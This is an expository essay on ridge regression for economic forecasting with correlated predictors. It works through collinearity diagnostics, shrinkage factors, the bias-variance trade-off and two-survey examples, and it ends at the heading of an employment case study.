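# Ridge shrinkage in economic forecasting regressions with correlated predictors: what it gains and what it costs in interpretation

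## Why least squares struggles when economic predictors move together

Ridge regression fits a linear equation when the explanatory variables are highly correlated. It adds a penalty on large coefficients to ordinary regression, which makes the coefficients smaller as a group. Hoerl and Kennard wrote *Ridge Regression* (1970) with applications in physics, chemistry and engineering in mind. The method has since become a standard tool in macroeconomic forecasting, because growth, employment, orders, prices and interest rates tend to rise and fall together. The penalty steadies the estimates and can improve the forecasts, but each coefficient no longer measures the effect of its own variable. Both the gain and the drawback stem from how unpenalised regression behaves on correlated data.

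### The forecasting regression

A forecaster who wants to know growth, inflation or unemployment $h$ periods from now can regress that target on indicators available today:

$$y_{t+h} = x_t'\beta + \varepsilon_{t+h}$$

Here $x_t$ contains the values of $K$ predictors in period $t$, $\beta$ contains their true coefficients, and $\varepsilon$ is what the predictors cannot explain, with variance $\sigma^2$. In *Macroeconomic Forecasting and Machine Learning*, for instance, Chi, Fan and colleagues (2025) forecast the unemployment rate one month ahead from a large set of macroeconomic and financial series.

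Least squares picks the coefficients $b$ that minimise the sum of squared errors in the sample. If the matrix $X$ holds the $T$ observations of the predictors and the vector $y$ holds the targets, the solution is $b = (X'X)^{-1}X'y$. Forecasters often standardise the predictors first, rescaling each series to mean zero and variance one. This leaves the least-squares forecasts unchanged but makes the coefficients comparable, since each gives the change in the target for a one-standard-deviation move in its predictor. It also simplifies the algebra by turning $X'X$ into $T$ times the correlation matrix. The intercept absorbs the mean of the target and plays no part in what follows.

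Now imagine rerunning history many times with the same predictors and fresh errors. Each run gives a different $b$. The gap between the average of these estimates and the truth is the bias, and their scatter around their own average is the variance. A forecast made from $x_T$ misses by $\varepsilon_{T+h} - x_T'(b-\beta)$, so the mean squared forecast error (the average squared gap between forecast and outcome) splits into

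$$\sigma^2 + \text{variance of } x_T'b + (\text{bias of } x_T'b)^2.$$

No choice of $b$ reduces $\sigma^2$. All the room for improvement lies in the other two terms, and least squares settles the trade between them at one extreme: it has no bias at all and accepts whatever variance results. (Two qualifications. Lagged values of the target among the predictors bring in a small bias of their own. And when $h$ exceeds one, successive errors overlap, so the variance formulas below need a correction. Neither changes the mechanism.)

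### Where the overlap comes from

Collinearity, or multicollinearity, means that some predictors are nearly linear combinations of others. Chi and colleagues describe strong co-movement as typical of macroeconomic datasets.

Many economic series share a trend. Consumption, wages and the money stock all grow with prices and population, so their levels are closely correlated even if nothing else connects them. Using growth rates removes most of the trend but not the business cycle. In a recession, orders, hours, hiring and share prices fall within a few months of each other. Some predictors also measure nearly the same thing, such as consumer price indexes with and without food and energy, or interest rates at neighbouring maturities. Lags add more near-duplicates, since this quarter's income is usually close to last quarter's.

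Accounting identities make the overlap exact. Smith (1987), in *The Trouble with Multicollinearity Measures*, gives the example of the government budget, where spending minus taxes minus money creation minus bond sales equals zero, so any three of these series determine the fourth. Likewise, any two of the nominal interest rate, the inflation rate and the real interest rate determine the third. If a regression includes every series in such an identity, $X'X$ has no inverse, and infinitely many coefficient vectors fit equally well.

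Short records also make correlated predictors harder to separate. Fifty quarters cover twelve and a half years and perhaps one or two recessions. Two indicators that react differently to an oil shock and to a banking crisis will look nearly identical in a sample that contains only one of these events. And once there are more predictors than observations, the predictors are exactly collinear, whatever the series are.

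### How overlap becomes instability

Substituting the model into the least-squares formula gives $b = \beta + (X'X)^{-1}X'\varepsilon$. The errors average zero, so $b$ is right on average. Its variance is

$$\text{Var}(b) = \sigma^2 (X'X)^{-1},$$

and if $X'X$ is close to having no inverse, some entries of the inverse are enormous.

The eigenvalues of $X'X$ show which ones. Any set of $K$ predictors can be rewritten as $K$ principal components: weighted combinations of the predictors, uncorrelated with each other, the first chosen to capture as much of the joint variation as possible, the next as much as possible of what remains, and so on. Each eigenvalue $d$ is the sum of squares of one component over the sample. A large $d$ belongs to a combination that moved a lot, such as the average of all the cyclical indicators. A small $d$ belongs to a weak direction, a combination that hardly varied,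 such as the difference between two nearly identical series. Least squares estimates the coefficient on a component with variance $\sigma^2/d$. Adding these up gives the total variance of all the coefficients:

$$\sigma^2 \sum_{i=1}^{K} \frac{1}{d_i}.$$

For standardised predictors the eigenvalues always sum to $KT$, so stronger co-movement only shifts variation from some directions to others. But the sum of the eigenvalues' reciprocals depends mostly on the smallest eigenvalues, and a single direction with little variation is enough to make that sum large. Hoerl and Kennard point out that the average squared distance between $b$ and $\beta$ is always more than $\sigma^2/d_{\min}$, however well the sample covers the other directions.

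They also show that the average squared length of the estimated coefficient vector equals the squared length of the true one plus that same total variance. So although each coefficient is right on average, the vector is systematically too long. The typical symptom is a pair of large coefficients with opposite signs on two series that measure almost the same thing.

### Two surveys, fifty quarters

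Suppose a forecaster predicts GDP growth from two surveys of business sentiment, both standardised, over 50 quarters. The surveys have a correlation of 0.95 and the error variance is 1. Then

$$X'X = 50\begin{pmatrix}1 & 0.95\\ 0.95 & 1\end{pmatrix},$$

with eigenvalues $50 \times 1.95 = 97.5$ and $50 \times 0.05 = 2.5$. The large one belongs to the sum of the surveys and the small one to their difference. Total variance is $1/97.5 + 1/2.5 = 0.41$, nearly all of it from the second term. The two coefficients share it equally, which gives each a variance of 0.205 and a standard error of 0.45.

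| | Correlation 0 | Correlation 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Eigenvalues of $X'X$ | 50 and 50 | 97.5 and 2.5 |
| Standard error of each coefficient | 0.14 | 0.45 |
| Standard error of $b_1 + b_2$ | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| Standard error of $b_1 - b_2$ | 0.20 | 0.89 |

The correlation between the two surveys makes the sum of their coefficients *easier* to estimate. The surveys rose and fell together for twelve years, and those shared movements provide evidence about the sum. They almost never moved apart, so the sample contains very little evidence about the difference between the coefficients. The estimation errors in $b_1$ and $b_2$ have a correlation of −0.95, so when one estimate is too high, the other is usually too low by about as much.

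If both true coefficients are 0.5, dividing by the standard errors gives a typical t-statistic of 1.1 for each coefficient and 7 for their sum. A forecaster who tests the coefficients one at a time will usually find neither significant, even though the two surveys together are clearly informative. With normally distributed errors, one of the two estimates is negative in about 27% of samples. The squared length of the estimated coefficient vector averages 0.91, against a true value of 0.5.

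These differences in the coefficients barely affect the fit. If the least-squares estimates were exactly (0.5, 0.5), replacing them with (1, 0) would raise the sum of squared residuals by 1.25, from a base of roughly 48. Moving the same distance in the other direction, to (1, 1), would raise it by 48.75, roughly doubling it. Hoerl and Kennard observe that the worse the collinearity, the further one can move from the least-squares solution without losing much fit. Small changes in the data, such as a revision or a few extra quarters, can therefore push the solution a long way along the weak direction.

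### Measuring it

The variance inflation factor isolates what overlap does to a single coefficient. Regress predictor $k$ on all the other predictors and call the resulting fit $R_k^2$. Then

$$\text{Var}(b_k) = \frac{\sigma^2}{T s_k^2} \times \frac{1}{1-R_k^2},$$

where $s_k^2$ is the predictor's sample variance, equal to 1 after standardising. The last fraction is the inflation factor. In the survey example it is $1/(1-0.95^2) = 10.3$, and its square root, 3.2, is the ratio of the two standard errors, 0.45 and 0.14. It picks up overlap with any combination of the other predictors, which a table of pairwise correlations can miss entirely. Take ten uncorrelated series and add their total as an eleventh predictor. The total is perfectly collinear with its parts, yet its correlation with each of them is only 0.32.

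The inflation factor doesn't show which other series are involved or how many separate near-dependencies the data contain. The condition number describes the dataset as a whole. Belsley and Klema (1974), in *Detecting and Assessing the Problems Caused by Multicollinearity*, define it as the largest singular value of $X$ divided by the smallest, which equals $\sqrt{d_{\max}/d_{\min}}$. For the surveys it is $\sqrt{39} = 6.2$. (Some writers report the ratio of eigenvalues, here 39, without the square root.) A large value means that at least one direction is weak compared with the strongest. The condition number also bounds how much small errors in the data can grow in the solution. This matters because published economic figures are rounded. Belsley and Klema estimate that a condition number of about 1,000 could, in the worst case, leave no meaningful digits in coefficients estimated from data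 accurate to three digits.

Belsley and Klema split the variance of each coefficient into one piece per singular value, which shows how much each weak direction contributes to it. In the survey example, the difference direction contributes 0.200 of each coefficient's 0.205, or 97.5%. They look for a small singular value that accounts for most of the variance of at least two coefficients, since a near-dependency involves at least two predictors. They add that even then the inflated variance may not matter in practice, because it is still small if $\sigma^2$ is small enough.

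Smith objects to all such measures because they depend on how the forecaster writes the equation. In his example, income explains consumption, and current income is the sum of a permanent and a transitory part. An economist can enter current and permanent income (correlation 0.94 in his data), transitory and permanent income (0.45), or current and transitory income (0.72). The three equations give the same fitted values and implied estimates, but the ratio of eigenvalues is 35 in one version, 6 in another and 17 in the third. In the version with the low correlation, the problem appears as a transitory component that hardly varies. Smith makes the same point with chemical data, where centring and scaling the variables cut one inflation factor from over two million to about two thousand but did not change the precision of the squared term's coefficient.

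He concludes that these measures can describe a dataset but shouldn't be used to decide whether to abandon least squares. That seems right, and it counts against the common habit of treating an inflation factor above 10 as an alarm. The survey regression exceeds that threshold, but this doesn't tell us whether it forecasts badly.

### When the forecasts suffer

Collinearity, however strong, does not bias least squares estimates or the forecasts built from them, so both remain correct on average. The variance of a forecast depends on the predictors' values when the forecaster uses the equation.

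If both surveys are one standard deviation above their means, the forecast uses $b_1 + b_2$, and estimation error adds only 0.02 to the unavoidable error variance of 1. If the first survey is one standard deviation above its mean and the second is one standard deviation below, the forecast uses $b_1 - b_2$, and estimation error adds 0.8. If the surveys were uncorrelated, it would add 0.04 in either case.

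As long as the old pattern holds, (1, −1) practically never occurs. The gap between the surveys has a standard deviation of 0.32 in this sample, so a gap of 2 is more than six standard deviations. Collinearity does not increase the estimation error averaged over the predictor values that do occur. Hillebrand and Lee (2012), in *Stein-Rule Estimation and Generalized Shrinkage Methods for Forecasting Using Many Predictors*, show that the total squared error from estimation, summed over the sample's own predictor values, is $K\sigma^2$, or $K\sigma^2/T$ per period, which is 0.04 here. In a weak direction the coefficient has a large variance $\sigma^2/d$, but the component it multiplies has a sum of squares of only $d$, so every direction contributes $\sigma^2$ to the total, whatever its eigenvalue.

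This result is less comforting when $K$ is large. With 130 predictors and 240 months of data, $K/T$ is 0.54, and estimation error adds even more to the forecast error variance for new months drawn from the same pattern. If the predictors are normally distributed, it adds $K/(T-K-1)$ times $\sigma^2$, or $1.19\sigma^2$, which more than doubles the variance. This formula does not depend on the correlations between the predictors. Chi and colleagues describe the problem as overfitting, and note that even simple linear models are prone to it once the number of predictors approaches the number of observations. Least squares therefore has two separate problems with macroeconomic data, since the large number of coefficients always makes forecasts less accurate and collinearity does so when the pattern changes.

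Castle, Fawcett and Hendry (2008), in *Forecasting with Equilibrium-correction Models during Structural Breaks*, work out how much. They assume that the forecaster has the right equation and that its coefficients never change, so that the only thing to shift is the behaviour of the predictors. Let $m_i = d_i/T$ be the average squared value of component $i$ in the sample and $m_i^*$ its expected squared value in the forecast period. The mean squared forecast error one step ahead is approximately

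$$\sigma^2\left(1 + \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\frac{m_i^*}{m_i}\right).$$

If nothing changes, every ratio is 1 and the formula gives $\sigma^2(1 + K/T)$. If a direction that used to be weak starts to move, its ratio can be very large. In their illustration, with 50 observations, the weakest direction has an average square of 0.0001 in the sample and 0.05 afterwards. Although 0.05 is unremarkable in itself, the ratio is 500, which adds $10\sigma^2$ to the forecast error variance. The survey regression is a milder case. If the correlation between the surveys falls from 0.95 to zero, the error variance rises from 1.04 to 1.41, and if the correlation reverses to −0.95, the error variance rises to 1.78.

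Forecast accuracy therefore depends more on how much the predictors' correlation differs between the sample and the future than on how strong it is. Smith shows this with two predictors whose variances stay the same. If their future correlation will be 0.95, a sample in which they correlate at 0.72 gives better forecasts than one in which they are uncorrelated, because the correlated sample provides more evidence about what happens when the predictors move together, as they mostly will in the future.

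*Correlation, causation and forecasting*, a section of Hyndman and Athanasopoulos's forecasting textbook, advises that collinearity is no problem for a forecaster who has good software and is not interested in the predictors' separate contributions, provided that future predictor values stay within their historical ranges. This condition is too weak if applied to each series separately, because the values must also stay within the predictors' joint historical range. At (1, −1), each survey is well within its own range, but the estimation variance is forty times what it is at (1, 1).

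The same textbook section warns that scenario forecasts are a different matter. Smith treats every use of a regression as a forecast at some chosen set of predictor values. Asking what happens if one survey rises by a standard deviation while the other stays unchanged is then a forecast at the point (1, 0), which lies well outside the pattern. Its estimation variance is 0.205, which is the variance of $b_1$. Reading a coefficient on its own therefore means forecasting for a situation that the sample hardly contains. Hoerl and Kennard note that anyone who hands over such an equation as a black box must warn users not to take partial derivatives, and they call that warning "a useless caution in practice".

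### A shortage of information

Textbooks long treated collinearity as a disease, with symptoms, tests and cures. Arthur Goldberger parodies this treatment in *A Course in Econometrics* (1991), in a passage reprinted by Giles (2011). He coins the term "micronumerosity" for having a small sample when estimating a mean, and writes about it the way textbooks write about collinearity. In the extreme case, the sample has no observations and the estimate is not unique. In milder cases, the estimate has a large variance, changes when a few observations are added, and may lead the investigator to wrongly accept that the mean is zero.

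Goldberger argues that least squares is no more to blame for imprecise estimates when predictors are correlated than the sample mean is when the sample is small. The survey example supports him. Fifty quarters of surveys correlated at 0.95 determine each coefficient about as precisely as five quarters of uncorrelated surveys would, so the standard error of 0.45 accurately reflects how little information the sample contains about each survey separately. Reducing it to 0.14 would take about 513 quarters, or 128 years.

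In the parody, Goldberger also mocks the standard warning that extra data won't help if they are "more of the same". Strictly, he is right, since doubling the sample halves every variance, but the warning has some merit because some quarters help far more than others. A typical new quarter adds 0.05 to the small eigenvalue of 2.5. A single quarter at (1, −1), which is hard to forecast, adds 2, as much as forty typical ones, and cuts the variance of $b_1 - b_2$ from 0.80 to 0.44. Castle and colleagues find the same effect after a break, where re-estimating with one observation from the new regime removes most of the extra error. In their illustration, that error falls from ten times $\sigma^2$ to about 0.9 times (they print 0.5, but their formula with their numbers gives 0.91).

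If the problem is a lack of information, neither rearranging the same data nor the popular remedy of deleting one of the overlapping predictors can fix it. Deleting a predictor amounts to assuming that its coefficient is zero, and Castle and colleagues conclude that this helps only when the predictor is irrelevant or nearly so. If the two surveys each have a true coefficient of 0.5, dropping one leaves the other with an average estimated coefficient of 0.975. While the surveys move together as before, the extra forecast error is 0.044, about the same as the full regression's 0.040. When they diverge to (1, −1), it is 0.97, compared with 0.80 for the full regression. The shorter regression therefore does worse in the situation that made collinearity a concern, even though the remaining coefficient has a reassuringly small standard error of 0.14.

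Belsley and Klema reach the same conclusion as Goldberger by a different argument. They treat collinearity as an identification problem, in which the data are not enough to choose between competing sets of coefficients, and they argue that only independent information resolves it. This information can be new data without the same collinearity or estimates from other sources, though they doubt that a spending propensity measured across households applies to a national time series. It can also be explicit prior beliefs about the coefficients. They therefore reject ridge regression unless it is based on a prior, because a purely mechanical adjustment adds no information to the data.

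Hoerl and Kennard partly concede this when they write that using their estimator is equivalent to assuming some bound on the size of the coefficients. Ridge therefore relies on an assumption from outside the data, and its results are only as good as that assumption. Least squares also makes an assumption, one that few forecasters of GDP growth would accept, which is that a coefficient of 50 on a standardised survey is no less plausible beforehand than a coefficient of 0.5.

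## How the ridge penalty trades bias for variance

Ridge regression replaces the indifference of least squares between a coefficient of 50 and one of 0.5 with a charge for size. The forecaster minimises

$$\sum_t (y_{t+h}-x_t'b)^2+\lambda\sum_{k=1}^{K} b_k^2,$$

where the first sum measures the fit and the second penalises large coefficients. With $\lambda=0$ this is least squares, and as the penalty λ grows, every coefficient approaches zero. The predictors need to be standardised, because otherwise the charge on a coefficient would depend on whether its series came in dollars or billions of dollars. The penalty leaves out the intercept, so heavy shrinkage pulls the forecast towards the target's average.

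Setting the derivative with respect to $b$ to zero gives $-2X'(y-Xb)+2\lambda b=0$. Collecting the terms in $b$ gives $(X'X+\lambda I)b=X'y$, and so

$$b_\lambda=(X'X+\lambda I)^{-1}X'y.$$

Ridge changes least squares only by adding λ to each diagonal entry of $X'X$. This raises every eigenvalue by λ, so the matrix can be inverted even when the regression contains all the terms of an accounting identity, or more predictors than observations. Van Wieringen (2015) shows in *Lecture notes on ridge regression* that the criterion is strictly convex, so the ridge solution is its only minimum. Hastie (2020) points out in *Ridge Regularization* that a tiny penalty such as 0.001 is enough to fix the numerical problem. Forecasters use much larger values because they also want to reduce the variance.

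### One shrinkage factor for each direction

Since $X'y=X'Xb$ for the least-squares estimate $b$, the ridge estimate is $b_\lambda=(X'X+\lambda I)^{-1}X'X\,b$. In the coordinates of the principal components, both matrices are diagonal. If $a_i$ is the least-squares coefficient on component $i$, the ridge coefficient on it is

$$\frac{d_i}{d_i+\lambda}\,a_i.$$

This fraction, the shrinkage factor, is close to one for directions in which the predictors varied a lot and close to zero for directions in which they varied little. Ridge therefore shrinks the least squares estimates most in the directions where they are least reliable.

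In the two-survey regression, a penalty of 5 gives shrinkage factors of 0.951 for the sum of the surveys (eigenvalue 97.5) and 0.333 for their difference (eigenvalue 2.5). Suppose that only the first survey matters, with true coefficients of (0.5, 0), and that an unlucky sample gives least-squares estimates of (1.2, −0.7). Ridge keeps 95% of their sum and a third of their difference, giving (0.55, −0.08). A sample with equal and opposite errors gives least-squares estimates of (−0.2, 0.7), which ridge changes to (0.09, 0.39). The second result still puts most of the weight on the wrong survey, but the two estimates of the first coefficient are now 0.47 apart instead of 1.4.

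Adding up the shrinkage factors gives the effective degrees of freedom,

$$\text{df}(\lambda)=\sum_{i=1}^{K}\frac{d_i}{d_i+\lambda},$$

which measures how flexible the fitted equation still is. It equals $K$ under least squares and falls towards zero as λ grows. In the survey regression it is 1.28, so the equation has two coefficients but little more freedom than an equation with one.

### What the penalty assumes

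Hastie shows that every ridge solution also minimises the sum of squared errors subject to $\sum b_k^2\le c$, where $c$ is the squared length of the ridge solution. Hoerl and Kennard also describe ridge as picking the shortest of all coefficient vectors that fit equally well. In the first unlucky sample, ridge cuts the squared length from 1.93 to 0.31 and raises the sum of squared errors by only 2, because most of the excess length lies along the weak direction.

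The penalty is also equivalent to a prior belief. Suppose that, before seeing the data, the forecaster believes each coefficient is an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2/\lambda$. If the errors are also normal, the posterior mean of the coefficients is exactly $b_\lambda$. The shrinkage factor for a component is then the data's share of the total precision, since the data contribute $d_i/\sigma^2$ and the prior contributes $\lambda/\sigma^2$. A penalty of 5 with an error variance of 1 implies a prior standard deviation of 0.45, which makes a coefficient of 0.5 unremarkable and one of 50 virtually impossible. Under this prior, the sum and the difference of the survey coefficients are equally uncertain, although the data measure one far better than the other.

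Hastie gives a third interpretation that needs no probability theory. The ridge estimate is the least squares estimate on a dataset with $K$ artificial observations added, one for each predictor. In each of them, that predictor takes the value $\sqrt\lambda$ while the others and the target are at their means. With a penalty of 5, the forecaster is adding two invented quarters, each with a different survey 2.24 standard deviations above its mean and the other survey and growth at their averages. These quarters reduce the variance of the estimates just as real quarters with the surveys far apart would, but their growth figures are assumed.

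### Why some shrinkage always helps

Write $\alpha_i$ for the true coefficient on component $i$. Ridge multiplies the least-squares estimate by $d_i/(d_i+\lambda)$, so its variance on that component is $\sigma^2 d_i/(d_i+\lambda)^2$. Its bias is $-\lambda\alpha_i/(d_i+\lambda)$. Summing over components gives the expected squared distance between the estimated and the true coefficients:

$$\underbrace{\sigma^2\sum_i\frac{d_i}{(d_i+\lambda)^2}}_{\text{variance}}+\underbrace{\lambda^2\sum_i\frac{\alpha_i^2}{(d_i+\lambda)^2}}_{\text{squared bias}}.$$

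Hoerl and Kennard proved in 1970 that some λ above zero always gives the coefficient estimates a lower total mean squared error than least squares does. Their proof compares how fast the two parts of that error, variance and squared bias, change as λ increases from zero.

1. The variance has slope $-2\sigma^2\sum d_i/(d_i+\lambda)^3$. At $\lambda=0$ this equals $-2\sigma^2\sum 1/d_i^2$, which is below zero and very steep if any direction is weak.
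2. The squared bias has slope $2\lambda\sum d_i\alpha_i^2/(d_i+\lambda)^3$. At $\lambda=0$ this is zero, because the bias starts out proportional to λ and its square therefore starts out proportional to λ².
3. The slope of the total at $\lambda=0$ is therefore negative, so a small enough penalty must reduce the total error.

In Hoerl and Kennard's words, one can "take a little bias, and substantially reduce the variance". Adding the two slopes also shows how far this is safe:

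$$2\sum_i\frac{d_i(\lambda\alpha_i^2-\sigma^2)}{(d_i+\lambda)^3}.$$

Every term is negative when $\lambda<\sigma^2/\alpha_{\max}^2$, where $\alpha_{\max}^2$ is the largest squared coefficient on any component. The total error therefore falls as $\lambda$ rises to that bound, so any penalty below it gives a lower error than least squares.

However, the bound depends on the coefficients the forecaster is trying to estimate. Van Wieringen therefore considers the theorem of limited practical use, though it does show which conditions favour ridge. For any penalty fixed in advance, ridge can do worse than least squares if the true coefficients are large enough. Hoerl and Kennard reply that real coefficients are never infinite.

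The theorem concerns the total error over all coefficients, so it does not show whether a particular forecast improves. C. M. Theobald settled that question in 1974, and *Ridge Regression from Poisson Resetting* (2026) credits him with working out the full matrix version of the error formula. Van Wieringen explains that any penalty below $2\sigma^2/\sum\beta_k^2$ lowers every quadratic measure of error, including the expected squared estimation error of a forecast at any single set of predictor values. *Finite-Sample Risk Approximation and Risk-Consistent Tuning for Generalized Ridge Estimation* (2025) extends the idea to an approximation of the error in nonlinear models, where a small enough penalty also improves predictions such as choice probabilities.

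Theobald's bound rises with the error variance and falls with the squared length of the true coefficient vector. Twenty coefficients of 0.025 have the same sum as a single coefficient of 0.5, but with an error variance of 1 the bound is 160 for the twenty coefficients and 8 for the single one. Van Wieringen concludes from a similar comparison that ridge works better when many predictors contribute about equally than when a few dominate.

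Comparing the two methods on a single component gives an exact rule. Ridge has the smaller error there whenever

$$\lambda\left(\alpha_i^2-\frac{\sigma^2}{d_i}\right)<2\sigma^2.$$

If the true squared coefficient is smaller than the least-squares variance $\sigma^2/d_i$, the left side is negative and a penalty of any size helps. Weak directions meet this condition easily because their small $d_i$ makes that variance large.

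### Objections to the 1970 foundations

Jensen and Ramirez (2008), in *Anomalies in the Foundations of Ridge Regression*, argue that the method rests on "little more than heuristics". They mainly dispute the claim that a ridge estimate has the best fit of all coefficient vectors of its length. Their evidence comes from a regression of monthly man-hours at 17 US naval hospitals on five badly collinear predictors. As the penalty rises from 0 to 1, the length of the coefficient vector falls from 395 to 12 and then rises to 251. On this scale, a penalty of 5 in the survey regression would be 0.1. Penalties of 0.081 and 0.12 both give vectors of length 31.5, but the second vector fits worse, so it cannot be the best fit for that length.

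Kapat and Goel (2010), in a reply also titled *Anomalies in the Foundations of Ridge Regression*, attribute the contradiction to mixing two scales. Jensen and Ramirez had applied the penalty to standardised predictors but measured the length of the coefficient vector in the original units, where the coefficient on patients' average length of stay is much larger than the others. On the standardised scale the squared length is $\sum a_i^2\,d_i^2/(d_i+\lambda)^2$, and every term falls as λ rises, so each length corresponds to one penalty and the claim holds. Jensen and Ramirez (2010), in *Anomalies in Ridge Regression*, "mostly concede" these corrections but maintain that lengths in the original units can rise and fall.

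Jensen and Ramirez are also right that fixing the cap $c$ in advance requires a different λ in each sample. The resulting estimate is then no longer a fixed multiple of least squares along each component, so the variance and bias formulas and the existence theorem do not apply to it. They agree that the theorem is valid for a fixed λ. Their objection therefore does not undermine the ridge formula, the shrinkage factors or the theorem, but it does mean that the cap only describes the solution in one given sample. In practice, forecasters seldom fix $c$ or λ in advance and instead use the data to help choose λ, which makes the formulas approximate.

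Jensen and Ramirez also complain that ridge can bring back the signs of collinearity it is meant to remove. In the hospital data, the largest variance inflation factor of the ridge estimates falls to about 9 at a penalty of 0.01 but reaches 452 at a penalty of 1. This is less alarming than it sounds, because the variance of each coefficient can keep falling while the inflation factor rises, as it does in the survey regression. The inflation factor there depends only on the strength of the correlation between the errors in the two coefficients. That correlation weakens from −0.95 to −0.65 at a penalty of 5, reaches zero at about 16 and approaches +0.95 for very large penalties, because by then almost all the remaining variation lies in the sum of the coefficients. The inflation factor therefore falls and then rises again.

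### Two different gains

When the true coefficients are (0.5, 0), both components have a squared coefficient of 0.125. The table compares least squares with ridge at a penalty of 5. Its lower rows include only the forecast error from estimating the coefficients, which adds to the unavoidable error variance of 1.

| | Least squares | Ridge, λ = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of the coefficients | 0.410 | 0.054 |
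| Squared bias of the coefficients | 0 | 0.056 |
| Total squared coefficient error | 0.410 | 0.110 |
| Average forecast error, correlation still 0.95 | 0.040 | 0.024 |
| Average forecast error, correlation falls to 0 | 0.410 | 0.110 |
| Average forecast error, correlation reverses to −0.95 | 0.780 | 0.196 |
| Forecast error with both surveys at +1 | 0.021 | 0.019 |
| Forecast error with the surveys at +1 and −1 | 0.800 | 0.200 |

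The coefficient error falls by 73%. Almost all of this reduction comes from the difference between the surveys, where ridge cuts the variance from 0.4 to 0.044 and adds a squared bias of 0.056. The ridge coefficients average 0.32 and 0.15, so they are biased, but in a typical sample they are much closer to the true values.

The forecasts improve far less as long as the surveys keep moving together. The average estimation error falls by 40%, but it was already small, so the total error variance drops only from 1.040 to 1.024. A forecaster would need several hundred quarters of forecasts to detect that difference. When the surveys are far apart, however, ridge cuts the estimation error by three quarters.

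Ridge's gain in coefficient accuracy is connected to its gain in forecast accuracy, but people who recommend ridge for collinear data often treat the two as the same. The total squared coefficient error equals the average squared forecast error that would result if the surveys moved independently. A large improvement in the coefficients is therefore a large improvement in forecasts for conditions that are rare in the sample.

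Compared with least squares, a large penalty can reduce the coefficient error while making forecasts worse. In this example, the coefficient error is lowest at a penalty of 8, where it is 0.105, hardly better than the 0.110 at a penalty of 5. Beyond 8 it rises again but never returns to the least-squares level of 0.41, since even setting both coefficients to zero gives an error of only 0.25. Under the old pattern, though, ignoring both surveys produces poor forecasts, adding 0.25 to the error variance where least squares adds 0.04. Ridge forecasts become worse than least squares once the penalty exceeds about 46.

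### When forecasts gain under an unchanged pattern

Dropping a direction from the regression removes the $\sigma^2/T$ that estimating its coefficient by least squares adds to forecast error. It also adds an error of $d_i\alpha_i^2/T$, the part of the target's variation that the direction explains. Ridge shrinks each direction partway, so it removes part of the first error and adds part of the second. Because every direction contributes the same $\sigma^2/T$, the possible reduction in error depends on the number of directions relative to the number of observations. Collinearity makes the added error smaller, because weak directions have a small $d_i$.

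Both effects are visible in an example with twenty surveys instead of two, still over 50 quarters. Only the first survey affects growth, and its coefficient is still 0.5. If every pair of surveys has a correlation of 0.95, one eigenvalue is 952.5 and the other nineteen are each 2.5. The next table shows the average forecast error from estimation, with the best penalty in brackets.

| | Least squares | Ridge, λ = 5 | Ridge, best λ |
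|---|---|---|---|
| 2 surveys, correlation 0 | 0.040 | 0.035 | 0.034 (8) |
| 2 surveys, correlation 0.95 | 0.040 | 0.024 | 0.023 (8) |
| 20 surveys, correlation 0 | 0.400 | 0.333 | 0.154 (80) |
| 20 surveys, correlation 0.95 | 0.400 | 0.067 | 0.030 (80) |

With twenty correlated surveys, a penalty of 5 reduces the total error variance from 1.40 to 1.07, an improvement that a forecaster would notice. The best penalty leaves only 1.5 effective degrees of freedom out of twenty. With uncorrelated surveys, the same reduction in variance requires shrinking directions that matter just as much as any other, so even the best penalty leaves five times as much error. (Finding the best penalty without knowing the true coefficients is a separate problem.)

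Ridge can improve forecasts even without collinearity if there are enough predictors. *High-Dimensional Asymptotics of Prediction* (2015) derives the forecast error of ridge when the number of predictors grows in proportion to the number of observations. With 240 months of data and 130 uncorrelated predictors that together explain half of the target's variance, the paper's formula gives an estimation error of about $0.44\sigma^2$ for ridge with the best penalty, against $1.2\sigma^2$ for least squares. In Hastie's simulation with 54 predictors and 100 observations, the least-squares coefficients are "wild but unbiased", while suitably shrunken ones are much closer to the true values and forecast better. Hastie also tries the James–Stein estimator, which shrinks all directions by the same proportion, but it does not do well in this example.

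All of these calculations assume errors that are uncorrelated over time, which fails at horizons beyond one period. *A Simple Approximation to the Distribution of the Ridge Regression Estimator* (2026), by economists at Cornell University, deals with this case. If $\Omega$ is the long-run variance of $x_t\varepsilon_{t+h}$, which includes its correlations over time, the variance of the ridge estimate is approximately

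$$T\,(X'X+\lambda I)^{-1}\,\Omega\,(X'X+\lambda I)^{-1}.$$

The bias keeps its usual form. The approximation also holds when λ is chosen from the data, provided that $\lambda/T$ converges as the sample grows. If λ stays fixed while $T$ increases, the eigenvalues become large relative to it, every shrinkage factor approaches one, and the ridge estimates approach the least-squares estimates.

The Cornell result assumes a small, fixed number of predictors, whereas the theories that allow many predictors exclude autocorrelation or other features of economic data. Neither covers a forecaster with 130 monthly series and a one-year horizon. The Cornell result also assumes that future predictors follow the same distribution as past ones. According to the paper, dropping this assumption can change the best penalty considerably.

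### A target driven by a weak direction

In the survey example, ridge did well when the surveys diverged because the true coefficient on their difference was modest. Now suppose that growth depends only on the gap between the surveys, with true coefficients of (1, −1). The predictors and the variance of every estimate are unchanged, but the squared coefficient on the weak direction is now 2 instead of 0.125.

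| True coefficients (1, −1) | Least squares | Ridge, λ = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Total squared coefficient error | 0.410 | 0.943 |
| Average forecast error, correlation still 0.95 | 0.040 | 0.065 |
| Forecast error with the surveys at +1 and −1 | 0.800 | 1.867 |

Ridge now does worse than least squares on every measure, and the gap is largest when the surveys diverge. At (1, −1), the correct forecast is growth of 2 above its average, but ridge forecasts 0.67 on average because it keeps only a third of the difference between the surveys. The existence theorem still holds, but its bound on the penalty has dropped from 8 to 0.5. A penalty of 0.5 would reduce the coefficient error from 0.410 to 0.343, while a penalty above roughly 1.25 makes the error larger than under least squares.

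Economic data plausibly contain such cases. Short-term and long-term interest rates rise and fall together, yet forecasters often look to the gap between them for signs of a recession. The eigenvalues depend only on the predictors, so forecasters cannot use them to tell whether such a gap matters. In *This Week's Citation Classic*, a look back at his early work on ridge, Marquardt writes that biased estimators have "a better batting average" on ill-conditioned problems, but that every such dataset allows some true coefficient vectors for which they bring no improvement.

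A forecaster who suspects that the gap between the two surveys matters can replace the surveys with their sum and their gap, both standardised. This leaves the least squares forecasts unchanged but alters the ridge forecasts, because the standardised gap varies as much as any other predictor and keeps 91% of its coefficient at a penalty of 5. Ridge's average forecast error from estimation falls from 0.065 to 0.034, below the 0.040 of least squares, even though the new predictors contain the same information as the original surveys.

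## A worked case: US employment from 1947 to 1962

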